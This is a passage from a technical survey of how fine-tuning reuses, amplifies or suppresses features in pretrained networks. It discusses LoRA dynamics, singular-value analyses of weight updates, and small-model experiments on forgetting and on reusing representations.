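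Boursier and Flammarion instead train the readout much faster than the features throughout. The spare neuron's readout weight then grows very large, which makes up for the neuron's tiny size and multiplies its gradient. The speed at which a neuron turns is proportional to 1/size², so a neuron a hundredth the size of the others turns ten thousand times as fast. It learns the missing feature while the other neurons barely move. The number of examples required grows with the number of input dimensions d but does not depend on m, whereas learning all the features from scratch requires at least on the order of m × d examples. It is less clear which method works better in practice, since Kumar and colleagues had found on one image dataset that training the readout first worked better than training it faster.

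The spare neuron makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning recruited an old feature or built a new one. The neuron initially pointed in a random direction, so the pretrained network did not represent the feature in any useful sense. But a researcher who traced the feature back through training would find a faint neuron in the pretrained network and might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had amplified a faint representation.

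### Which features fine-tuning prefers

Fine-tuning data are usually compatible with many combinations of features. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out which combination gradient descent chooses in a linear network where each feature depends on one input coordinate. If feature i has hidden weight wᵢ and readout weight vᵢ, its strength is their product. Pretraining gives it some strength aᵢ, a new readout then starts near zero, and fine-tuning gives it strength βᵢ. Among all solutions that fit the data, fine-tuning finds the one with the lowest total cost, where each feature costs

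a·q(2β/a), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2),

taking a and β as positive.

The penalty for using a feature at strength 1 is 0.93 if its pretrained strength was also 1, 8.6 if it was 0.01, and 27 if it was one millionth. So fine-tuning strongly favors features that pretraining made strong. Among faint features, the exact strength matters much less, since making a feature ten thousand times fainter only triples its penalty. This fits the step-by-step account, in which faint weights grow exponentially as long as there is an error to drive them.

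Lippl and Lindsey also found that fine-tuning can select a small subset of the pretrained features. They trained image networks on 98 categories and fine-tuned them to distinguish two others. In vision transformers, the fine-tuned representation had fewer effective dimensions, and nearly all of those were inherited from pretraining. A convolutional network behaved this way only when they shrank its weights before fine-tuning, which also made it more accurate.

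Two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to fine-tuning. For example, a feature of strength 1 may have a hidden weight of 10 and a readout weight of 0.1, or the reverse. If a new readout replaces the old one, it receives a much stronger feature from the first network than from the second. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, showed that the relative size of the layers' weights before pretraining determines how a feature's strength is divided between the layers. The relative size therefore affects whether fine-tuning reuses pretrained features or readily learns others, although in their linear model it does not affect which function pretraining learns. They also proved that a network cannot have both the strongest possible bias toward pretrained features and the strongest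 possible bias toward using few features.

Experiments on a convolutional image network broadly agreed with the mathematical predictions. Starting with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. Networks trained from different random seeds might differ in ways that do not show up in their outputs.

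### How LoRA changes the dynamics

LoRA adds a correction to the feature matrix B. We write the correction as CA because B is already in use, so the features become (B + CA)x. Developers normally start C at zero and A at random values, so the correction is zero at first.

Let G be the gradient for the whole matrix, (f − y)v xᵀ. The chain rule gives the gradient GAᵀ for C and CᵀG for A. On the first step A does not move, because C is zero, but C does. With learning rate η, the features' matrix changes by

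−η·G·AᵀA.

This is the ordinary fine-tuning step, −ηG, multiplied by a random matrix. That matrix averages to a multiple of the identity over the possible starting values of A. Tomihari and Sato proved that, at sufficiently high rank, LoRA's first-order effect through the features is close to a scaled copy of full fine-tuning's. The scaling factor can be very small, which is why changes to the features contributed only 0.04% in RoBERTa.

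If A and C both start at zero, training changes neither, as with the feature that is neither active nor read. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, Xu, Min and colleagues (2025) identify this as a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although better solutions exist. The analysis in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) also requires a nonzero starting value, because training stalls at zero.

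The effect of LoRA also depends on which matrices it adapts. If it changes only B in the worked example and v stays frozen at (1, 0), the inert feature remains inert because the second row of G is zero. The network can still use the second input coordinate, but only by copying it into feature 1. Using the inert feature directly requires a change to v.

Xu and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network in which LoRA adapts both layers and the new task differs from the old one along a single direction. Training first aligns the correction with that direction and then enlarges it. Up to logarithmic factors, training time is proportional to 1/(σs), where σ is the size of the required change and s is the strength with which the pretrained weights already transmit the direction (the larger value, if the two layers differ). A change of the same size therefore takes roughly ten times as long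 along a direction transmitted a tenth as strongly. The analysis assumes that the required change lies along a direction that the pretrained weights already single out, so it cannot show whether LoRA would build a new one. Measurements of trained weights are needed to determine whether real LoRA updates follow existing directions.

Stronger pretraining can also slow LoRA down. In Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, the target depends on one direction ω* in the input, and the pretrained model already has the weights μω*, with μ between 0 and 1. LoRA adds uω, where the number u and the direction ω are both trainable. Let m be the alignment between ω and ω*. If the target is linear, the average loss is

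½[(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)um + u²].

Near the start, when u and m are small, gradient descent follows

du/dt = −u + (1 − μ)m and dm/dt = (1 − μ)u.

The correction and its alignment reinforce each other through the factor 1 − μ, the part of the target still missing. The correction at first points in a nearly random direction and mostly adds error, so the term −u shrinks it. Solving the equations gives exponential growth at the rate ½[√(1 + 4(1 − μ)²) − 1]. This rate is 0.21 for μ = 0.5 and 0.0099 for μ = 0.9, so the better-pretrained model takes about 21 times as long to leave the starting region. That model starts with a much lower error, but in Nwemadji and colleagues' simulations the less-pretrained models reached the solution first.

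This result is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that stronger pretrained weights speed up learning. Their analysis varies the pretrained strength separately from the size of the required change, whereas in the single-direction model better pretraining leaves less to change. In both analyses, learning is slower when less change remains.

The slowdown also depends on the target function. When the target is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, a little pretraining (μ up to about 0.2) slightly speeds up the escape. Some polynomial targets have an intermediate value of μ at which the reinforcing term vanishes and the model never escapes. Squaring the training labels early in training removes this obstacle.

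Nwemadji and colleagues then tested small vision transformers, with less conclusive results. They pretrained one on handwritten letters and used LoRA to adapt it to pictures of clothing. Between an early checkpoint and the last one, accuracy on letters rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, while accuracy on clothing after adaptation fell from 80.2% to 77.5%. An even earlier checkpoint reached 79.0% on clothing. Longer training on letters may have made the transformer too specialised, whereas in the mathematical model pretraining moves the weights towards the new target. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

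All of this concerns a direction that the model already uses and needs to use more strongly. It does not show that stronger pretraining would make fine-tuning slower at bringing an unused direction into use.

### Where large models break the assumptions

A linear network gives each feature the same readout weight on every input. In a language model, Shafran and Geva found that the output's sensitivity to a direction varies with the prompt. Gradient descent would completely ignore a direction only if it were both inactive and unread on every prompt in the fine-tuning data, which is probably rare. A deep network also has no fixed division between features and readout. A matrix in a middle layer takes earlier features as input and helps compute later ones, so one change to its weights can both connect an inert direction and reshape a later feature.

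Small-step theories such as Tomihari and Sato's treat the gradients of the output as constant during training. In the worked example, this assumption would leave out the changes to the inert feature's row, which begin only on the second step. Such a theory also cannot describe a feature that starts near zero and grows until it dominates, so its success early in training is not evidence against anything new developing later.

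Boursier and Flammarion's theory allows new features, but its guarantee requires the number of dimensions to be at least on the order of the square of the number of old features. Ignoring the constant, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for only 64 old features, whereas sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries for language models contain many times more latents than dimensions. The proof also assumes that the features are perpendicular to one another, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

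The choice of optimiser may matter most for faint features. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. A weight whose gradient is exactly zero still doesn't change. But if feature 2 in the worked example started with weights of 0.001, Adam's first step would move them by about 0.1, as much as it would move feature 1's weights. Faint features grow slowly largely because of plain gradient descent, and fine-tuning with Adam may bring them into use much sooner.

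## Evidence from changes in the weights

Researchers can see what real fine-tuning does by subtracting a model's weights before training from its weights afterwards. For a weight matrix W, the difference is the update ΔW. Comparing ΔW with W requires no prompts or probes, and it led to an early version of the idea that fine-tuning brings out what a model already contains.

### What it means for a matrix to emphasise a direction

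A matrix takes in one vector and produces another. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this operation into separate channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Channel i takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The v's are perpendicular to one another, as are the u's, and both are called singular vectors. W emphasises a direction if its singular value is large. For example, if σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 0.1, an input of length 1 along v₁ produces an output of length 10, while an input of length 1 along v₂ produces an output of length 0.1. The overall size of the matrix, ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

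### The amplification factor

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and examined a matrix from the 48th of its 96 layers. It was a query matrix, which helps determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. Let U hold the output directions of ΔW and V its input directions. Then UᵀWV measures how strongly W already carried the update's inputs to the update's outputs, and the amplification factor is

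‖ΔW‖ / ‖UᵀWV‖.

| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Strength of W along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Strength of W along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Strength of W along its own top directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Amplification factor | 21.5 | 1.9 |

The pretrained weight matrix W is stronger along the LoRA update's directions than along random ones, so Hu and colleagues concluded that the update builds on something W already contains. But W is much weaker along the update's directions than along its own top directions, so the update does not simply repeat those top directions. Hu and colleagues suggest that LoRA may amplify features that were "learned but not emphasized in the general pre-training model".

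An amplification factor of 21.5 is not strong evidence of amplification, because an update of the same size in random directions would have a larger one. For r random input and output directions in a matrix with d rows and columns, ‖UᵀWV‖ is about r‖W‖/d. With ‖W‖ = 61.95 and d = 12,288, this gives 0.02 at rank 4, which matches the table, and a factor of about 340. For the update's own directions, ‖UᵀWV‖ is 0.32, which is 16 times as large, and this difference is the evidence that W already contained something relevant.

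The amplification factor's fall to 1.9 at rank 64 is also partly arithmetic, because ‖UᵀWV‖ grows with r even for random directions, whose factor falls from about 340 to 11. Hu and colleagues took the fall to 1.9 as a sign that a task needs only a few strongly amplified directions.

The factor also depends on which input directions W connects to which output directions, so it can be large even when W weights both directions strongly. Suppose W has two strong channels, from v₁ to u₁ and from v₂ to u₂, and the update links v₁ to u₂. W emphasises both v₁ and u₂, yet u₂ᵀWv₁ = 0, so the factor is infinite. Hu and colleagues also compared the directions separately. The overlap between the update's top four directions and the strongest 10% of W's was barely above 0.2, where 1 would mean that the strongest 10% fully contained them. Random directions would score about 0.1, so the update lay mostly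 outside W's strongest directions but overlapped with them more than random directions would.

### Why a weakly weighted direction may still be in use

A direction with a small singular value in one weight matrix can still affect the model's computation. Many attention heads and feed-forward blocks read the residual stream, so a direction that one query matrix shrinks to almost nothing may strongly affect the output of another matrix. A large activation can also make up for a small singular value. In the two-channel example, an activation of 50 along v₂ produces an output of 5, while an activation of 0.1 along v₁ produces an output of 1. The effect also depends on what later layers do with that output.

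The weights of a matrix don't show how often ordinary inputs activate the directions it reads. A weakly weighted direction may therefore still be active, and ordinary inputs may never activate a strongly weighted one. A strongly weighted direction may also have no effect because later layers don't use what the matrix writes.

A singular value of zero is enough to show that a direction is inert only if no other matrix reads that direction, as with the disconnected directions that Makelov and colleagues studied inside feed-forward blocks. A zero in a query matrix would show only that this matrix does not read the direction.

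A single channel uvᵀ of an update, like a rank-1 edit to GPT-2 XL, could connect an inert direction v to a quiet direction u. A researcher could not distinguish this from an update that links two directions the model already uses by looking at the weights alone. They would have to run the base model, measure its activations along v, and steer it along both v and u. Even then, they would learn little about v if the update acts mainly as a constant shift in the activations, as some LoRA updates do.

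### New singular directions under LoRA

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. They compared each of the ten strongest singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix, and called it an intruder dimension if its highest cosine similarity was below a chosen threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. On mathematics, LoRA at rank 2,048 resembled full fine-tuning.

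The GPT-3 figures are compatible with both this result and the idea that LoRA amplifies existing directions, although the two seem to conflict. If the rank-4 update were spread evenly over its four directions, each would have a singular value of about 3.5. The root-mean-square singular value of W is 0.56, and at most about 320 of its 12,288 singular values could be as large as 3.5. The update could therefore put new directions among the strongest in the combined matrix even though W already contained a weak version of the same connections.

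An intruder dimension may also be a direction the pretrained model already represented, even though it differs from every pretrained singular vector. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the pretrained singular vectors span the whole space, and an equal mixture of all of them has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 with each. The base model's activations may well have varied along that mixture. If they did, and the model did not use that variation, an intruder dimension could result from fine-tuning putting the direction to use. But Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a sufficiently large random vector to a matrix should also produce an intruder dimension.

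They also tested how much the fine-tuned models depend on these directions. In LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics at rank 256, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and reversed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Reducing ordinary singular vectors of similar strength made that damage worse. In RoBERTa at rank 1, where the intruder dimension may hold most of the update, reducing it to 10% of its strength lowered accuracy on one task by 18.7%. Intruder dimensions can therefore carry some of what the model learned, but at higher ranks their full strength seems to be mostly a side effect. Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

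Si, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Specific Directions*, raise a related objection to the original LoRA analysis. The singular directions of ΔW are unlikely to match any singular direction of W, so it is unclear which directions W had supposedly learned. They measure the change along each of W's own channels and divide it by that channel's singular value, σᵢ. In one layer of LLaMA-7B, only a few channels had high rates of change, and these tended to have small singular values. This is partly because dividing by a smaller σᵢ gives a higher rate, although the channels with the very smallest singular values did not always have the highest rates.

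The definition also excludes changes that link the input of one channel to the output of another. W has zero original strength there, so even a tiny change would have an enormous rate. Excluding these changes makes sense for a ratio, but they are the ones most likely to connect an existing input direction to something new.

Whether fine-tuning adds new directions or amplifies existing ones may also depend on the type of weight matrix. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied medical language models using what they call tuning vectors, which capture the directions in which fine-tuning shifts the weights. These vectors mainly added new directions to feed-forward layers and amplified existing directions in attention heads. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices, which may partly explain why they found amplification.

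Removing the tuning vectors lowered average accuracy on ten medical tests from 72% to 25% in a model based on Llama-3. Accuracy fell only from 80% to 74% in a model based on Qwen2.5, and hardly changed in one based on Phi-3.5, which had started as a chat model. Tanwar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made little difference to which feed-forward neurons were active on medical articles. This is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning activates quiet directions on a wide scale. But they counted a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero, so they would have missed neurons that went from weakly to strongly active.

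### Which directions stay stable

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* that fine-tuning vision and language models barely rotated the leading singular vectors of their weight matrices. When they restored the pretrained singular vectors in fine-tuned versions of BERT but kept the fine-tuned singular values, performance hardly changed. Using random vectors instead made it much worse. Exchanging the top 30 singular vectors between models fine-tuned for different tasks also reduced performance only slightly.

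Yu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly reweights the leading channels and that the weakest channels contribute little. This conflicts with the LoRA paper's reading, in which the important changes lie outside the directions W emphasises. But BERT's matrices have at least 768 channels, so exchanging 30 leaves most in place, including any weak ones that changed. The tasks' classifiers may also account for some of the performance. The experiment shows that the leading vectors are largely interchangeable between tasks, but not where each model stores what is specific to its task.

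In a second experiment, they froze all the singular vectors and trained only a small block of coefficients for the top k channels. This method was competitive with other efficient methods on a set of language tasks while training 0.2% of the parameters. The block could send the input of one channel to the output of another, so training could change the connections between the leading directions as well as the strength of each direction.

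*Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighting alone by training only the singular values of the weight matrices in image models. With models pretrained on natural images, this method beat full fine-tuning in 8 of 12 comparisons. With models pretrained on satellite and other Earth-observation data, the method averaged 66% accuracy at identifying crops, compared with 84% for full fine-tuning. So reweighting existing channels is sometimes enough, depending on the model and the task.

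### Comparing real updates with random ones

Any sufficiently small update leaves the leading directions nearly unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that stability depended mainly on the size of the update, and secondarily on its alignment with W, which explained some cases where large updates left the leading directions in place. To show that fine-tuning preserves pretrained structure, a researcher therefore needs to compare the fine-tuning update with a random update of the same size.

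For the crop task, Turkoglu and colleagues measured the overlap between the 32 strongest directions of each weight matrix before and after training, where 1 means no change. After fine-tuning, the average overlap was 0.39 in attention layers and 0.37 in feed-forward layers. After random updates of equal size, it was 0.67 in attention layers and 0.72 in feed-forward layers. Fine-tuning changed these directions more than random updates did in six of the seven models. The seventh had matrices so narrow that 32 directions covered a quarter of the space.

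One possible explanation is that real updates concentrate more of their size in a few directions. Such an update has a larger top singular value than random noise of the same total size, so it can turn W's leading directions further even if it does not target them. Comparing the real update with a random one that has the same singular values would help to show whether the real update targets those directions.

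The updates in the crop experiment were also unusually large, at around 90% of the size of the pretrained weights. In the natural-image models they were about 5%, and the overlap averaged 0.99. Chat training more closely resembles the natural-image case. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found updates of 1 to 13% of the size of the weights in seven pairs of base and chat models. The findings of stable directions in BERT and disturbed ones in the satellite models therefore don't contradict each other, because they come from different kinds of training.

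Altaf compared real and random updates by their effect on the effective rank of W, which summarises how evenly its singular values are spread. Earlier work had found that chat training barely changes this number and taken it as a sign that the training is superficial. Random updates barely changed it either, though by 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones. For Qwen3-0.6B, he also tested the resulting models on school mathematics problems:

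| Weights | Change in effective rank | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 59.5% |
| Base + random update | 0.50% | 4 to 5% |
| Base + random directions, real singular values | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Base + real update (the chat model) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

The prompts for the base and chat models differed, so we can conclude little from the five-point gap between them. But an update with random directions ruined the model even though its singular values were exactly those of the real update. The effect on behaviour depends on which directions the update connects, which a summary of the singular values leaves out.

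Two updates can share many of their top directions even when only one of them taught the model the task. Hu and colleagues found that separate LoRA runs share some of their top directions, and took these to be the most useful for the task. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another copy on the same data with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in half the pairs. The first model chose the preferred response in 65% of new pairs, while the second was at chance. Yet the top 16 directions of their updates overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two runs on real preferences and far above the 0.02 to 0.04 expected by chance. Most of the shared directions therefore seem to come from training on the same kind of text, and the part of the update that taught the model the preferences hardly shows up among its strongest directions.

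## Experiments on small models whose knowledge is known

Researchers who find a direction in a fine-tuned language model can rarely tell whether pretraining produced it or whether the base model ever used it. One way to find out is to train a small model from scratch on artificial data whose rules the researchers wrote, so they know what the model had to learn in pretraining. They can also train a comparison model without that knowledge, to test whether fine-tuning recovers old knowledge or quickly teaches something new.

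### Wrappers around an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) pretrained small transformers on strings of the letters a, b and c. Each prompt included a task, such as counting how often a letter occurs in the last 40 positions. In one version, the task was to count a in nearly all the counting prompts and b in only 0.1% of them. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings that each contained exactly one more b than a.

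A model can take a shortcut on these data by counting the a's and adding one. The fine-tuned model did well on new strings with the same regularity and badly on strings without it, as we would expect if it took the shortcut. Its accuracy at counting a's fell sharply. Jain and colleagues argue that the ability to count a's was still intact and that fine-tuning had added a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of it, although the model's answers alone might suggest that the ability had been erased. They tested this by deleting neurons, probing, and training the model further.

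Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by about −w·∂L/∂w, so a single gradient calculation is enough to estimate which deletions should most improve the counting of a. After fine-tuning with a learning rate about a hundredth of the pretraining average, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a but made it less accurate at counting b. Deleting neurons is unlikely to create a counter, so the original counter for a probably survived fine-tuning, with a few neurons altering its result.

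Linear probes gave consistent results. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes recovered the count of *a* at each layer about as well as in the pretrained model. The exception was the model that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining and was fine-tuned with a learning rate ten times higher.

The last test was to train the models to count a again. Models that had often counted b in pretraining recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so needed about 3,000. A comparison model, which had learned to count b first and had never counted a, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only with the higher learning rate. So the old ability sped up learning, but in the shortcut case the advantage was modest, and recovery took far more than the "few gradient steps" mentioned in the paper's abstract.

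Jain and colleagues define a capability as something a linear readout can recover from one of the model's layers. By this definition, a model can have a capability that never affects its answers. Another of their experiments shows that whether a model uses a capability can depend on the prompt. They used several markers that all meant "count". In pretraining, one marker appeared with every letter and two others only with a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b using the first marker. With that marker, the model could no longer count a, although they could still recover the count from its middle layers with a probe. With either of the other markers, it counted a perfectly, provided b had been common enough in pretraining.

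The researchers also pretrained models with 91 million parameters on children's stories, some of which had a plot twist that the prompt asked for. They tried to remove this ability by fine-tuning on stories without twists. In some runs, they also added requests for a twist to the prompts of stories that had none, so that the model would learn to ignore such requests. They then trained on stories with twists and measured how often the model produced one:

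| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned to ignore requests for twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The last two models started at the same rate, but the one that had once written twists recovered sooner. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each was probably measured on about 16 stories, and the difference at 30 steps may be 9 stories against 5. All six fine-tuned models were ahead of the comparison model at 30 steps, which is more convincing.

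### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long a representation lasts after the behaviour it supports disappears. They used an artificial grammar in which each sequence starts from one hidden symbol. A rule replaces this symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, each of which can be replaced by any of six synonymous pairs. No pair can replace more than one symbol, so every sequence has only one possible derivation.

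The researchers pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar. They then deleted three of the grammar's six rules for each symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences from the remaining rules. The new data omitted the deleted rules but never contradicted them. The share of deleted rules in the sequences the model generated soon fell from about half to almost zero.

To see whether the model still recognised the deleted rules, Luo and colleagues took a sequence x, replaced one pair in it with a deleted synonym to get x′, and compared the activations at the position that predicts the last token. Their measure is the average over many sequences of

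q = (1/d) Σ ĥᵢ(x)·ĥᵢ(x′),

where d is the number of activations and ĥᵢ is the i-th activation after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1. If the model treats the two pairs as synonyms, q is about 1. If it treats them as different symbols, q falls to a lower reference value. It stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps than the model needed to stop writing the deleted rules.

A linear probe for the hidden symbol gave the same result. The researchers fitted the probe only on sequences from the kept rules and tested it on pairs from the deleted rules, so it could not have learned the deleted rules itself.

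The fine-tuned model also kept using these representations. When deleted pairs appeared early in a sequence and the right continuation followed the kept rules, its predictions stayed close to optimal until q began to fall. So the deleted rules no longer affected what the model wrote, but they still affected how it interpreted its input. The representations were not fully inert, although they would seem so in a test that looked only for deleted rules in the output. Putting deleted rules in the prompt did not lead the model to write them, so this suppression was harder to get around than in the counting experiment.

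### Why the two speeds differ

Luo and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, t steps move it a distance of about ηt. If the pushes are random, most of them cancel, and the typical distance is η√t. Moving a weight by a distance D therefore takes about

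D/η steps under a steady push and (D/η)² steps under random ones.

For example, if D = 0.01 and η = 0.0001, a steady push takes 100 steps and random pushes take 10,000. If η is 0.00003 instead, they take about 330 and 111,000.

In runs at three learning rates η, the time until the model stopped writing deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, and the time until it stopped recognising them was proportional to 1/η². The fine-tuning data seem to steadily discourage writing the deleted rules but neither encourage nor discourage recognising them, so that ability lasts until random changes wear it away. This may also help explain why the old counting ability survived best at low learning rates.

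Two interventions support the explanation. In one, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very improbable. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted rules any further, but q fell on the same schedule. In the other, they added a pull toward the pretrained weights. A strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run, but the model stopped writing the deleted rules just as quickly.

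Fine-tuning can change the network's features even when q is near 1, because q compares kept and deleted synonyms at the same point in training, and both could have changed together. Luo and colleagues also trained a linear approximation of the network, whose features are fixed. It suppressed the lowest-level rules as quickly as the full network did but was slower at the higher levels, so changes in the features contributed even to the fast phase.

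Their results also imply that slow relearning is not good evidence that a representation has gone. In a single run, they retrained the model on the full grammar from various points in fine-tuning. Before the representations decayed, it relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. But the relearning time started to rise while the probe was still almost perfect, because continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable and retraining had to undo this.

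### From English and French to English only

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer of 34 million parameters. They pretrained it on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French. To measure what remained of its French, they compared its activations on real French sentences with those on the same sentences with the words scrambled. The two sets of activations began to grow more alike after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was losing the ability to represent what a French sentence means.

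Retraining on both languages gave similar results. When retraining began before about step 100, the model recovered French almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. Events followed the same order in an English–Turkish version, where the languages are much less similar.

The order is the same as in the grammar experiment, but the gap is much smaller. A hundred steps here is about 3 million tokens, and the ability was largely gone after about 30 million. This is possibly because English and French share much of the network, so training on English directly changes weights used for French. If so, the drift in natural language is not purely random, and the long survival of the deleted grammar rules is a poor guide to how long a suppressed ability lasts in practice.

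### Old facts in a new kind of prompt

In these experiments, fine-tuning suppresses an ability that the model once had. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) studied whether fine-tuning can put stored facts to a new use. They pretrained a two-layer transformer on artificial descriptions of 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute, analogous to a landmark's country or construction year. The wording before an attribute showed which kind was coming.

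The test removed that wording. It was equivalent to a prompt that pairs Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then names the Parthenon. To answer "Greece", the model has to infer from the examples that the prompt is about countries. After pretraining, the model recalled the facts well in the original format but was almost always wrong in the new one. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the new format using only half of the subjects, and it learned to answer for the other half too.

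Fine-tuning had not shown the model any facts about those other subjects, so the facts must have come from pretraining. But Vasudeva and colleagues found that fine-tuning also produced a compact representation of the kind of attribute the examples had in common. The model was using knowledge from pretraining through a mechanism created by fine-tuning, which combines two of the five accounts of fine-tuning. The result was the same when the fine-tuning prompts had a few filler words between each subject and its attribute and the test prompts had none, so the model had learned more than an exact prompt format.

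### Pretraining as a lottery

Whether fine-tuning can reuse a representation may depend on the form that pretraining happened to give it. To study this, Yang and Park used an artificial world from Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), with about 5,000 cities represented to the model only by numbers. The model is pretrained on the results of seven geometric tasks, such as finding the distance between two cities, but not on the coordinates of the real cities. The tasks require it to infer where the cities are, and a rough world map appears in its activations.

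In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each on a new task, computing the signed angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test combined cities from both regions and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

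The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and 216 scored no higher than 0.205, which Yang and Park treat as no real generalisation. Median accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data was 0.89, and many models that failed the test did just as well on these examples as models that passed.

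Small differences in loss do not explain this. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Chance during fine-tuning was not the main cause either. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance. A model's score also did not predict how well its initial weights would do with a different data order, or its data order with different initial weights, so neither alone explains a good result. A probe for the new task's answer, applied before fine-tuning, identified good models somewhat better than the loss did, but not reliably.

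### Copying the representation and copying the behaviour

These are correlations, so Yang and Park changed the representations directly. In one experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the model benefited from the correct geometry, not just from a fixed label for each city. A good map is therefore sufficient for high accuracy on this test, but the model read the supplied coordinates instead of using a map of its own.

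The next experiment used maps that models had learned. Yang and Park took a model that generalised well, the teacher, and trained a poor one to reproduce its activations. On ordinary pretraining text, they minimised

‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the activation vector after the fifth of the six layers. They then fine-tuned the recipient on the angle task with this term still in the loss. For comparison, they trained other copies of the recipient to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the same text. The table gives the accuracy on combinations of cities from both regions.

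| Method | Poor model A | Poor model B | Model that never saw the regions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The model in the last column had no pretraining examples that related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, so it formed two separate maps. When Yang and Park supplied such examples after pretraining, none of 25 runs scored above 0.205. Copying the teacher's activations, however, joined the maps well enough for some generalisation, even though the angle examples never mixed the regions.

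Pulling a poor model's activations toward their own pretrained values did not help either, so the gain did not come just from holding the activations steady. The teacher's term also had to stay in the loss during fine-tuning. When the researchers copied the representation first and then fine-tuned normally, without that term, one recipient reached 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other reached 0.10, so the copied representation evidently did not survive normal fine-tuning.

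The comparison with behaviour is also uneven. The recipient gets 128 numbers for each token from the activations, which are taken only one layer before the output. The next-token probabilities contain much less information about the map, and the two models already agreed on the most likely token 81% of the time. The experiment shows that matching outputs on ordinary text does not transfer the map, but matching them on a wider range of prompts, chosen to reveal the map, might still do so.

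### Fitting the task by reshaping the map

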